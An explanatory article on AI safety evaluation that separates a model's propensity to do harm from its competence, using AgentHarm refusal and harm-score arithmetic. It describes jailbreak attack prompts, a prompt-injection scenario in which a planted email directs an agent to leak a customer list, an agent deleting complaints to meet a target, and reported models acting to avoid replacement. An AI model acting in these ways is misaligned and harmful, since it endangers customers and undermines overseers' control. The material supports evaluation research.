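# Separating Harmful Propensity from Harmful Competence in AI Safety Measurements

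## Two causes of a harmful result

To estimate how much harm an AI system could do, evaluators often give it a harmful task and record how far it gets. The result depends on both the system's propensity and its competence. Propensity is how likely it is to go along with a harmful request, or to choose a harmful action that nobody asked for. Competence is how well it carries out a harmful task once it tries. A system can be high in one and low in the other, and each calls for different precautions, so evaluators have reason to measure them separately.

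Most of the systems that evaluators test in this way are language models. These programs learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and can therefore write prose, answer questions and produce working code. Suppose a fraudster gives four language models each a list of a bank's customers and an email account, and asks them to pick out the oldest customers and email them in the bank's name to ask for their passwords.

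| Model | What it does | Harm recorded | What would make it harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing and able | Sends convincing messages | Yes | Nothing further |
| Willing but unable | Agrees, muddles the list, sends nothing usable | None | More skill, or help with the hard steps |
| Able but unwilling | Declines | None | Anything that weakens its refusals |
| Neither willing nor able | Declines, and would have failed anyway | None | Both changes together |

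A test that records only whether a customer received a usable fraudulent message gives three of these models the same score, zero. The willing but unable model could become harmful after an upgrade, because only its lack of skill protects customers. With the able but unwilling model, safety depends on how firm its refusals are. The model that is neither willing nor able has both barriers to harm. Recording refusals alongside harm identifies the model that tried and failed, but it doesn't distinguish between the two that refused, because a refusal ends the test before the model has shown any skill.

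"Willing" here means that a model complies at a high rate, and implies nothing about wants or intentions inside the model. Willingness and competence both come in degrees. A real model might refuse the fraudster's job seven times out of ten, and only some of the messages it writes the other three times would fool a customer.

After a model has learned from text, developers train it to follow instructions. In refusal training, they reward it for declining requests they consider harmful. Its refusal rate is the share of harmful requests it then declines. Refusal training mainly changes propensity, so a model that has learned to decline requests for malicious code can usually still write code.

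An attack prompt, also called a jailbreak, is text that someone adds to a request to make a refusal less likely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a survey of research needs, cites a competition whose entrants found over 60,000 exploits against the safety guardrails of 19 AI products. So a model has no single propensity. Its rate of compliance depends on the requests, their wording and how much effort an attacker makes. Measured competence also varies with the tools the model has and with elicitation, the effort that evaluators make to get its best performance.

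A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets evaluators compare models. Casper and Mindermann use the word for measurements of both capabilities and tendencies, so calling a test a benchmark does not specify which of the two its score reflects.

An agent is a language model that acts through tools over several steps, such as reading files, running programs, browsing websites or sending email, often with little human oversight. After agreeing to a harmful task, an agent is more likely than a chatbot to fail at it. A chatbot that writes one fraudulent email on request has done most of the harm it can do. An agent carrying out a fraud has to read a customer list, get into an account, recover from errors and send the messages, and it can fail at any step.

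### Three ways in which harm arises

The fraudster's request is one of three ways a harmful task can reach a model, and "going along" means something different in each.

When a user explicitly asks for something harmful, propensity is the chance that the model complies. Evaluators can estimate it from the refusal rate if they treat partial answers carefully. AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious requests to agents, tests this case.

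In a prompt injection, the user is innocent, and a third party plants an instruction in material that the agent reads. For example, a bank employee asks an agent to summarise the morning's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward the customer list to an outside address. Propensity here is the chance that the agent follows the planted instruction, which is harder to interpret than compliance with a user. The agent may forward the list because its training did not make it averse to leaking data, or because it failed to register that the instruction came from a stranger's email, which looks more like a lapse of skill. A good result is just as ambiguous, because the agent may have recognised the trick, or it may have failed to navigate the inbox and never opened the message.

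The agent may also choose a harmful action unasked, during ordinary work. Suppose the bank wants complaints closed faster, and its agent finds that it can do this by deleting the difficult ones. Nobody requested the deletions, so there is no refusal rate to compute. Propensity here is the share of opportunities for harm that the agent takes when it also has a harmless option. The evaluator has to build those opportunities into the test. PropensityBench does this by offering agents a harmful tool next to a safe one.

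Casper and Mindermann report that, in certain scenarios, today's models use what limited ability they have to undermine human control, for instance to avoid being replaced. They also judge that these abilities are still insufficient for a loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. In those scenarios, and for that danger only, the systems they describe are closest to the willing but unable model.

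An agent that deletes complaints by mistake causes harm because it lacks competence, and a more skilful agent would do so less often. The deleted files look the same whether the deletion was deliberate or accidental, so an evaluator who wants to count only deliberate harm needs evidence of how the deletion happened, such as a record of the agent's steps.

### From "alignment" to "propensity"

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) is an early statement of the distinction, and later work keeps returning to it. The paper is concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It calls for two kinds of evaluation. Dangerous capability evaluations would establish what harm a model is able to do, in nine areas including cyber-offence, deception and copying itself onto other computers. Alignment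 evaluations would establish whether the model has the propensity to use its capabilities for harm.

Shevlane and colleagues' rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. Under that rule, a model that is able but unwilling to cause harm counts as dangerous, and its developer needs strong controls against misuse and strong evidence of good behaviour before releasing it. A model that is willing but unable cannot be assumed safe either, because, as Shevlane and colleagues point out, users or other AI systems can sometimes supply a skill that the model lacks, which a test of the model on its own would miss.

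Their alignment category covered whether a model pursues its own goals or resists shutdown, and also whether it resists malicious users who try to access its dangerous capabilities. Refusing the fraudster and not deleting the complaints therefore both counted as alignment. They left incompetence at important tasks out of scope because they considered existing tests of accuracy and robustness the most relevant there.

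Later work at first kept the terms of the 2023 scheme. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) repeats its definition of alignment evaluations almost unchanged. "Propensity" then became the usual name for the whole category. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines propensities as a model's systematic tendencies to produce particular behaviours, citing *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of the literature on evaluation methods. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), Romero, Li and colleagues define capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. They prefer "propensity" to "alignment" because it is less loaded.

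The newer definition is also much wider, since it covers flattery, stereotyping and extraversion. Going along with harm is only one of the many tendencies it includes, and is probably several separate tendencies itself. Under this definition, a model that reliably refuses malicious users could still take a harmful shortcut in its own work.

By July 2025 the distinction had reached European regulation, through the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool, developed by 13 independent experts, to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models; the experts who led the drafting assumed between 5 and 15 companies. An appendix to the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists factors that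 might give rise to systemic risk, alone or in combination: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 "affordances" and other sources. This last group concerns the model's configuration and surroundings, such as its access to tools and the degree of human oversight. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers must therefore examine more than what their models can do.

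The Code defines propensities as "inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns". Its list includes misalignment with human intent, a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, lawlessness, power-seeking and collusion with other AI systems. It also includes lack of reliable performance and a tendency to "hallucinate" (to state falsehoods as fact), which come closer to the incompetence that Shevlane and colleagues had set aside. The Code lists vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails under affordances, whereas the 2023 scheme treated resistance to malicious users as part of alignment. A result for "propensity" in the Code's sense may therefore leave out how well a model resists attack prompts, which strongly affects whether the fraudster gets his emails.

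The rules also require less evidence on propensities than on capabilities when a provider wants to treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference on benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, within a negligible margin of error. For propensities, the provider needs only to know of no difference that would foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and a provider that investigates less will know of fewer differences. In full evaluations, by contrast, providers must apply state-of-the-art elicitation to propensities as well as capabilities, and at least match the efforts of the people likely to misuse the model.

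One reason for this imbalance may be that capabilities are easier to put on a scale. More of a capability never hurts. In item response theory, the statistics behind many human examinations, the chance that a test-taker of ability $\theta$ succeeds on a question of difficulty $b$ is $\sigma(a(\theta-b))$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and $a$ sets its steepness. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that propensities need a different curve, because a task can punish too much of a tendency as well as too little. They give each question a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$ and multiply two S-curves:

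$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma(a(\theta-b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u-\theta))$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, and $A$ scales the curve so that its peak is 1. The curve is high between the two limits and falls on both sides. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the last factor becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary capability formula. Readiness to comply behaves like this over a mixed set of requests, because a model with too much of it helps a fraudster and a model with too little refuses a bank employee drafting a warning about fraud.

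In their experiments, capabilities and propensities together predicted performance better than either did alone, which supports treating them as distinct quantities. However, the four propensities they tested were a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge, none of which is a readiness to do harm. Looking back on the work, Romero and colleagues attribute the gain from adding propensities to the last of the four, on benchmarks where half the questions can't be answered from the accompanying passage.

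Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also find that existing propensity tests often confound propensity with capability or refusal mechanisms when the situations vary in difficulty. Many of these tests only ask a model what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) criticizes this practice and classes most current safety assessments as such questionnaires. The criticism applies most strongly to agents, because their harm comes from what they do with tools.

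*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which gives a fair picture of expert opinion, had a section on "dangerous capability and propensity assessment", and the 2026 edition also pairs the two. Casper and Mindermann recommend measuring a system's propensities to judge how likely its dangerous capabilities are to cause harm. For loss of control, they describe propensity as how often, and why, AI systems use capabilities that undermine human control. Explaining why takes more than measuring a rate, since an agent that deletes complaints to hit a target may behave quite differently once the target changes. They consider the science of evaluating both properties not fully mature, and they say that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

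## How refusal and competence combine in one harm score

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 100 harmful tasks and scores each run from 0% for no progress to 100% for a completed task. The agent refuses 40 tasks, scoring 0% on each, and averages 70% on the other 60. Its harm score is the average over all 100 tasks, which is 0.6 × 70%, or 42%. Its non-refusal harm score is 70%, because this score averages only the runs where the evaluator detected no refusal.

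Refused runs can earn marks too. An agent might pick out the bank's oldest customers, as the fraudster asked, and decline only when it has to write the email. The full formula therefore needs a term for partial credit:

$$H = (1-R)\,C + R\,L$$

$H$ is the harm score, $R$ the refusal rate, $C$ the non-refusal harm score, and $L$ the average credit the agent earned in runs it refused.

The formula splits an average into two groups of runs, so it holds for any model and any set of tasks, apart from rounding. It is useful because it shows how much each part affects $H$. If $C$ rises by ten points, $H$ rises by only $10(1-R)$ points, or 1.5 points for a model that refuses 85% of requests. If $R$ falls by ten percentage points, $H$ rises by a tenth of $C-L$, which is usually larger for a more skilled model. Rearranging gives $C-H=R(C-L)$, so the gap between $C$ and $H$ is the amount by which refusals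 lowered the score.

Evaluators tend to read $R$ as propensity and $C$ as competence. Both readings are approximate, and the results below include cases where each is wrong.

### AgentHarm's tasks and scoring

In *AgentHarm* (October 2024), Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues introduced this way of scoring agents because earlier tests of attack prompts could count an attack as a success when the model stopped refusing, even if it then produced nothing useful. Their harm score rewards only progress on the malicious task.

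The benchmark has 110 base tasks written by hand, ten in each of 11 categories of harm, including fraud, cybercrime, harassment and terrorism. Each task has four versions, for a total of 440. The versions differ in whether the instructions are detailed or leave some things for the agent to work out, and in whether they include a hint about which tool to use first. Each task requires two to eight different tools. The 2024 results below come from the 264 versions in the public test set.

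All the tools are synthetic. The email tool sends nothing, and the search tool returns prepared pages. This makes the benchmark safe and cheap to run, but also easier than the same tasks would be with real tools. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the tasks as relatively easy and the results as proxies for harm. A high $C$ on AgentHarm therefore shows that an agent can chain a few tools in the right order, which takes much less skill than running a fraud.

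Each task has its own grading rubric. In one task, the user asks the agent to find a forger and order a fake passport by email. The rubric checks whether the agent used every required tool, used them in the right order, wrote to the right address, and asked for a passport with the right personal details. Code checks everything except the content of the email, which a language model marks as a pass or a fail. An agent that passes only some of the checks gets partial credit. Because some criteria are open-ended, even a fully successful run can score below 100%.

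A separate language model, the refusal judge, decides whether the agent refused. It examines all the agent's messages, because agents sometimes decline after using several tools. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), which uses a later version of the judge, explicitly states that a run counts as refused if any one message is a refusal, which is why $L$ can be above zero.

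Because the refusal judge is separate from the rubrics, $H$ stays the same if something misleads the judge, although $R$ and $C$ will be wrong. An evaluator can spot the error when a high harm score appears beside a high refusal rate. *ANCHOR* (2026), a later audit of agents that work through a computer's command line, instead uses a single prompt to have one judge decide whether the agent refused and rate how harmful its work was from 0 to 100. One misreading by that judge can therefore distort both figures.

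AgentHarm's results do not list $L$, but the identity gives it from the other three figures. For most models tested without an attack, $L$ is 5% or less, which is small enough to ignore. But under the milder of the paper's two attacks, Claude 3 Opus refused 84.5% of tasks, with a non-refusal harm score of 84.0% and an overall harm score of 29.5%. The runs without a refusal account for only 13 of those 29.5 points, so more than half of the measured harm came from runs that the judge had classed as refusals.

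As a defence, Andriushchenko and colleagues added a line to the agent's instructions telling it to refuse malicious requests. Mistral Large 2's refusal rate rose from 1.1% to 32.7%, but its harm score fell only from 82.2% to 69.1%. The runs it didn't refuse could contribute at most 67.3 points, so some of the score must have come from runs counted as refusals. If the harm score on non-refused runs stayed near its original 83%, the refused runs averaged a harm score of about 40%. Either the agent did much of the work before declining or the judge misclassified some runs, so it would be a mistake to treat a run counted as a refusal as harmless.

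### GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o

The clearest example of refusal and competence moving a harm score in opposite directions comes from two OpenAI models that are now well out of date. Their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the arithmetic applies to any pair of models.

| Model | Condition | Harm score ($H$) | Refusal rate ($R$) | Non-refusal harm score ($C$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
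| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No attack | 62.2% | 0.8% | 62.7% |
| GPT-4o | No attack | 48.4% | 48.9% | 90.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Attack prompt | 62.0% | 0.4% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4o | Attack prompt | 72.7% | 13.6% | 84.2% |

Without an attack, GPT-4o's harm score is nearly 14 points lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The difference comes entirely from refusals. GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly ever refused, but when GPT-4o did comply, it got much further with the task. Andriushchenko and colleagues read the run logs to find out why. GPT-3.5 Turbo more often invented the details a tool needed, and it recovered less well from the resulting errors. It also called tools all at once when one depended on the output of another. When a task required messages to several people in a database, it sometimes sent one and stopped.

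Swapping the factors between the two models shows how much each factor matters. A model with GPT-4o's competence and GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate would score 0.992 × 90.1%, or about 89%. The opposite combination would score about 32%, not counting partial credit.

| | GPT-3.5 Turbo's competence | GPT-4o's competence |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals** | 62% (measured) | 89% (calculated) |
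| **GPT-4o's refusals** | 32% (calculated) | 48% (measured) |

How many points of the difference come from refusals depends on whether refusals or competence is changed first. Starting from GPT-3.5 Turbo, if competence changes first, the score rises by 27 points and then falls by 41 when refusals change. If refusals change first, the score falls by 30 points and then rises by 16. The net drop is 14 points in both cases. The contributions differ because the factors multiply, so a refusal prevents more harm in a model that would have done the task well.

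The swap also assumes that GPT-4o would have done as well on the tasks it refused as on those it accepted. This is plausible because it scored 89.9% on the benign twins, which are harmless tasks built to need similar steps.

A break-even refusal rate puts the comparison in a more useful form. It is the rate at which the more competent model does exactly as much measured harm as the less competent one. Call the weaker model A and the stronger one B. Setting B's harm score equal to A's and solving for B's refusal rate gives

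$$R^{*} = \frac{C_B - H_A}{C_B - L_B}$$

With no partial credit, this reduces to $1 - H_A/C_B$. For GPT-4o against GPT-3.5 Turbo, that gives 1 − 62.2/90.1, or about 31%. Counting the 5% credit that GPT-4o received in refused runs raises it to about 33%. GPT-4o's actual refusal rate was 48.9%, which is 16 to 18 points higher, and the attack prompt cut that rate by 35 points.

Under attack, the break-even rate is about 26%, because GPT-4o's non-refusal harm score was slightly lower than without the attack. GPT-4o's refusal rate had fallen to 13.6%, below break-even, so its harm score rose above GPT-3.5 Turbo's. GPT-3.5 Turbo had almost no refusals to lose, and its limited skill kept its score at around 62% with or without the attack. An evaluator who looked only at the harm scores without an attack would have wrongly picked GPT-4o as the safer model to expose to determined misusers.

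The reversal also gives a rough check on how well the identity predicts scores. If GPT-4o had kept its original competence while its refusal rate dropped to 13.6%, it would have scored about 78%. It scored 72.7%. The five-point gap may mean that the tasks it had been refusing were harder for it, or that the attack prompt made it less competent, but the identity cannot be used to determine which.

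A refusal rate also depends on the setting in which the evaluator measures it. Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote some of the tasks as chat requests that needed no tools. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of these requests, compared with 50.0% of the comparable agent tasks. Using the chat refusal rate in the formula for an agent would therefore have made GPT-4o look much safer than it was.

Two Claude models show how refusals can hide a difference in skill. Claude 3 Haiku refused 83.7% of tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2%. Their non-refusal harm scores were 61.7% and 91.0%, though each is based on only about 40 runs. Because both models refused so often, this 29-point gap in $C$ shrank to 2.4 points in $H$ (11.1% against 13.5%). When both models were given the same attack prompt, Haiku refused slightly more than before and its harm score fell to 6.6%, while Sonnet's refusal rate fell to 16.7%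 and its harm score rose to 68.7%. Neither the original harm scores nor the refusal rates predicted this difference.

More refusals can even accompany more harm. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro refused 75.5% of tasks, about ten points fewer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and still had a lower harm score, 7.4% against 13.5%. Its non-refusal harm score was only 29.3%. (An error in the programming interface forced Andriushchenko and colleagues to leave out about 16% of the tasks for Gemini models, so the comparison is approximate.)

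### Results on newer models

Few published AgentHarm results on later models give all three figures. *AgentHarm Benchmark*, a leaderboard at Princeton University, gives them for several models from late 2024, including o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. The harm score for o1 was 13.9%, close to the 11.6% for an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, o1 refused fewer tasks than Claude (75.6% versus 88.1%) and scored lower on the rest (54.9% versus 92.0%).

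Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, ran eight newer models on 176 AgentHarm tasks, with and without an attack prompt similar to the original. The paper reports harm scores and refusal rates but not non-refusal harm scores ($C$). Since $L$ cannot be negative, the identity still limits $C$ to at most $H/(1-R)$.

| Model | No attack: $R$ | No attack: $H$ | Ceiling on $C$ | Attack prompt: $R$ | Attack prompt: $H$ | Ceiling on $C$ |
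|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 48.9% | 10.1% | 20% | 56.8% | 23.7% | 55% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 47.7% | 38.9% | 74% | 0.0% | 85.3% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.2% | 51.8% | 80% | 26.7% | 55.9% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 23.3% | 61% | 44.9% | 22.8% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.6% | 10.2% | 89% | 94.9% | 4.3% | 84% |

Without an attack, GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had nearly the same harm score, even though one refused about half the tasks and the other nearly nine in ten. GPT 5.2 and DeepSeek 3.2 refused at almost the same rate, but DeepSeek's harm score was nearly four times as high. Under attack, DeepSeek stopped refusing altogether, and its harm score more than doubled.

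GPT 5.2's ceiling of 20% is strangely low, since GPT-4o had the same refusal rate in 2024 and scored 90.1% on the tasks it didn't refuse. The newer model can surely still use a search tool and send an email, and it scored 62.3% on the harmless versions of the tasks. A more likely explanation is that in many runs it held back in ways the refusal judge did not count, for instance by doing only an innocuous part of the job. Andriushchenko and colleagues saw a mild form of this in GPT-4o, which sometimes wrote a post discouraging self-harm when the task was to encourage it. When a model behaves like this, $C$ reflects some unwillingness as well as competence.

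Under attack, GPT 5.2's harm score rose from 10.1% to 23.7%, while its recorded refusals rose slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. The whole increase must therefore have come from $C$ or $L$. An evaluator who tracked only refusals would have concluded that the attack failed.

*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) finds the same gap between refusing and succeeding in AI agents for scientific work. It compares refusal rates with attack success rates, the share of harmful requests that end in a harmful answer. When asked directly, OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna gave a harmful answer 2.7% of the time but explicitly refused only 46.0% of the time. In about half the cases, it neither explicitly refused nor gave a harmful answer. The refusal count relied on keywords, so it probably missed politer evasions.

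In one test from the same paper, both factors changed at once. Under an automated attack, GPT-5.5 on its own refused 80% of requests, and the attack succeeded on 2%. When the testers ran the model inside ChemToolAgent, software that gives it chemistry tools, refusals fell to 6% and successes rose to 60%. Assuming that no refused request counted as a success, the success rate on requests the model didn't refuse rose from 10% to about 64%. The fall in refusals alone would have raised the overall success rate from 2% to about 9%, and the higher success rate on unrefused requests alone would have raised it to about 13%, but together they raised it to 60%. The 10% figure rests on very few cases because the test used only 50 requests, but the two changes multiply whatever its exact value.

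Comparing harm scores across papers is riskier than comparing them within one. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o never refused harmful tasks in the basic set-up and had a harm score of 0.31. With no refusals, $H$ equals $C$, so its measured competence was about a third of its competence in the original AgentHarm tests. Adding a step in which the agent reasons about safety and can choose to refuse raised the refusal rate above 90% and lowered the harm score to 0.07. The instructions, tools and scoring all affect these figures, so a harm score from one set-up may be misleading when applied to another.

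Comparing the overall score with the non-refusal score helps developers of safeguards tell whether a defence makes an agent refuse or only makes it less capable. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) follows AgentHarm in reporting both scores, and applies the same reasoning to harmless tasks. Several defences lowered agents' scores on those tasks. The gap between the two scores suggested that much of the drop came from needless refusals and that the agents could still do the tasks they attempted.

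Developers' own reports can be less informative. xAI has published a single AgentHarm figure for each version of several Grok models: 0.08 and 0.10 for two versions in the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), 0.14 and 0.04 in the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), and 0.30 in the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). The company presents the figure as a test of refusals, calling it an "answer rate" in the first two cards and a "violation rate" in the third. If 0.30 is the share of tasks that the model did not refuse, that figure alone doesn't determine the harm score, which could be 27% with a $C$ of 90% or 6% with a $C$ of 20%. The contents list of xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has no AgentHarm entry.

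Chatbot studies that rate harm on a scale have the same problem. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) places refusals in the lowest harmfulness category, and Claude models received low ratings partly because they refused most often. Someone comparing two models on such a scale also needs their refusal rates.

### Repeated tries

All these scores describe what happens on an average attempt. A person who wants something harmful can ask again, so a model with a low harm score may give little protection against someone who keeps trying.

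If a model refuses a request with probability $R$, and each try is independent of the others, it refuses all of $k$ tries with probability $R^k$. The chance that it complies at least once is

$$1 - R^k$$

If a model refuses 95% of the time, the chance that it complies at least once is 5% with one try, 40% with ten, and 92% with fifty. The user also needs a compliant run to succeed. If 60% of compliant runs do, each try has a 3% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in fifty tries is about 78%. Retrying gives the model more chances both to comply and to get the task right.

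Independence is a strong assumption, and the formula gives the worst case for a given average refusal rate. Suppose a model always refuses 90% of requests and refuses the remaining 10% half the time. Its average refusal rate is also 95%. After fifty tries it will almost certainly have complied with every request in the second group and none in the first, so the overall figure is 10%, far below 92%. If it always refuses the same 95% of requests and always complies with the rest, retrying gains nothing. In general, for requests with different refusal rates $R_i$, the share that gets compliance within $k$ tries is one minus the average of $R_i^k$. This can't exceed $1 - \bar{R}^k$, where $\bar{R}$ is the average refusal rate, because $x^k$ is convex.

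Evaluators therefore need to know whether a model refuses the same requests each time, which a single average doesn't show. One published result falls between the extremes. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* reports attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks of 4.7% after one attempt and 63.0% after a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of the hundred would have succeeded about 99% of the time. The attacker could also learn during each campaign of attempts, which should have raised the rate further, so the shortfall suggests that some targets resisted consistently. Even so, the success rate after a hundred attempts was more than 13 times the rate after one.

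Andriushchenko and colleagues tested repetition on AgentHarm itself, using the attack prompt. For their main results, they had set the models' temperature to 0, which makes a model choose the most likely word each time, so repeating a request changes little. For this experiment they set it to 1, which allows more chance in the choice of words, ran the tasks five times and kept the highest score.

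| Model, under the attack prompt | Single run, temperature 0 | Average run, temperature 1 | Best of five, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.7% | 70.7% | 83.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.7% | 65.1% | 79.7% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 80.5% | 67.4% | 90.8% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still refused some tasks under attack, so part of their gain probably came from getting past refusals. Both models still seem to have refused some tasks on all five tries, though. If refusals were independent, GPT-4o's refusal rate of 13.6% would lead to five in a row on only about one task in 20,000. With almost no refusals left, its best-of-five score should have been at least as high as its non-refusal harm score of 84.2%, and probably higher, since it takes the best of several runs. Instead, it was slightly lower, as was Claude's, at 79.7% against 81.9%. The comparison is loose because the non-refusal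 scores come from runs at temperature 0.

Mistral Large 2 gained the most, 23 points, and needs a different explanation. It had refused nothing under the same attack at temperature 0. Unless the higher temperature made it start refusing often, the gain must have come mainly from variable competence. Its average score also varied far more than the others', with a standard deviation of 8.5 points against 0.7 for GPT-4o and 1.3 for Claude. It apparently did the same task badly on one run and well on another, and the best-of-five score counted only the best run. A model can be unreliable on an average attempt and still give a user who keeps trying most of what they ask for.

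Repeated attempts help a user more when he can recognise a good result and discard the bad ones without consequences. A fraudster can read five drafts of an email and use the most convincing. He gains less from five runs of an agent that sends its messages as it goes, because customers would also receive the clumsy ones, and some would call the bank.

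## Why competence measured only on complied requests can mislead

A model's non-refusal harm score covers only the tasks it didn't refuse, so two models that take the same benchmark can be scored on quite different sets of tasks. If one refuses mostly hard tasks and the other mostly easy ones, their scores will differ even when they are equally skilled.

Suppose a benchmark has 50 mild requests and 50 severe ones. A model that tried them all would average 90% on the mild tasks and 40% on the severe tasks, so its true competence over the whole set is 65%. In fact it refuses 10% of the mild requests and 90% of the severe ones. It attempts 45 mild tasks and 5 severe tasks, and its non-refusal harm score is

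$$C = \frac{45 \times 90\% + 5 \times 40\%}{50} = 85\%$$

Other patterns of refusal would give the same model very different results, even if refused runs earn nothing in every case:

| Mild requests refused | Severe requests refused | Refusal rate ($R$) | Non-refusal harm score ($C$) | Harm score ($H$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 65% | 65% |
| 10% | 90% | 50% | 85% | 42.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 65% | 32.5% |
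| 90% | 10% | 50% | 45% | 22.5% |

With skill fixed and half of all requests refused, $C$ ranges from 45% to 85% in this table, depending on which requests are refused. This selection effect can also make an attack prompt appear to reduce skill. If an attack removed every refusal from the model that had refused mostly severe requests, $C$ would fall from 85% to 65% even though the model's skill had not declined.

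To put this generally, let $a_i$ be the chance that a model attempts task $i$, and $c_i$ the score it would average on that task if it tried. Then

$$C = \bar{c} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,c)}{\bar{a}}$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the true average competence and $\bar{a}$ is the share of tasks attempted, which is $1-R$. The covariance is positive if the model tends to attempt the tasks it is good at, and negative if it tends to refuse them. In the worked example the covariance is 0.10, and dividing it by $\bar{a} = 0.5$ gives the 20-point error. If attempts are unrelated to skill, $C$ is right on average, however often the model refuses. But a given nonzero covariance causes a larger error when the model refuses more, because $\bar{a}$ is smaller.

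Refusals need not depend on how difficult a task is. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested models on harmless research tasks in the life sciences, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered only 108 of the 181 tasks on preparing and analysing data. The paper measured each task's difficulty by the share of marks that eight other models lost on it. That share averaged 0.31 for the tasks Fable refused and 0.26 for those it answered, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

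Fable's refusals clustered by topic, with no clear link to difficulty. It refused all ten data-preparation tasks on protein stability, where the other models lost less than 15% of the marks. It answered all four tasks that linked predicted gene activity to disease, where the other models lost about two-thirds of the marks. On the analysis tasks it answered, Fable averaged 83.8, above the 81.7 of the best model in the ranking. Huang and colleagues still left Fable out of the ranking and printed the share of tasks answered beside each of its scores. They point out that such scores aren't comparable with scores on the full benchmark, even when refusals show no clear link to difficulty.

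### What follows without any assumption about refused tasks

A model might have failed every task it refused, or done every one perfectly. An evaluator who rules out neither possibility can say only that its true competence lies in the range

$$(1-R)\,C \;\le\; \bar{c} \;\le\; (1-R)\,C + R$$

The width of this range is the refusal rate itself. Adding more tasks of the same kind does not narrow it. Applied to AgentHarm's public results, the formula gives:

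| Model | Condition | $R$ | $C$ | Range for true competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No attack | 0.8% | 62.7% | 62% to 63% |
| GPT-4o | No attack | 48.9% | 90.1% | 46% to 95% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No attack | 85.2% | 91.0% | 13% to 99% |
| GPT-4o | Attack prompt | 13.6% | 84.2% | 73% to 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Attack prompt | 16.7% | 81.9% | 68% to 85% |

Without an attack, GPT-4o's range contains GPT-3.5 Turbo's, so those results alone don't establish that GPT-4o was more skilled. Under attack, the bottom of GPT-4o's range is ten points above the top of GPT-3.5 Turbo's, which does establish that GPT-4o was more skilled, provided that the attack prompt didn't add skill. On Princeton's *AgentHarm Benchmark* leaderboard, the 37-point gap in $C$ between o1 and the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet by itself doesn't establish which is more skilled, because o1's range (13% to 89%)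 lies within Claude's (11% to 99%).

Partial credit can raise the lower limit on a model's competence. If a model earned some credit before refusing, and would have scored no lower had it continued, its competence is at least its harm score $H$. For Claude 3 Opus under the milder of AgentHarm's two attacks, this raises the lower limit from 13% to 29.5%.

These ranges are deliberately pessimistic. GPT-4o is very unlikely to have failed every task it refused while scoring 90% on the rest, but ruling that out requires evidence beyond the runs it didn't refuse.

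### AgentHarm's public and private tasks

AgentHarm's results show how unstable $C$ can be. Andriushchenko and colleagues kept 30% of the tasks private, partly to check whether models had learned the public ones in training, and ran seven models on both sets.

| Model | $R$, public set | $C$, public set | $C$, private set | Change in $C$ | Change in $C$ under the attack prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
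| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.8% | 62.7% | 66.0% | +3.3 | −2.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.0% | 77.5% | 75.1% | −2.4 | −1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 90.1% | 84.6% | −5.5 | −9.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 76.1% | 79.7% | 62.6% | −17.1 | −1.1 |
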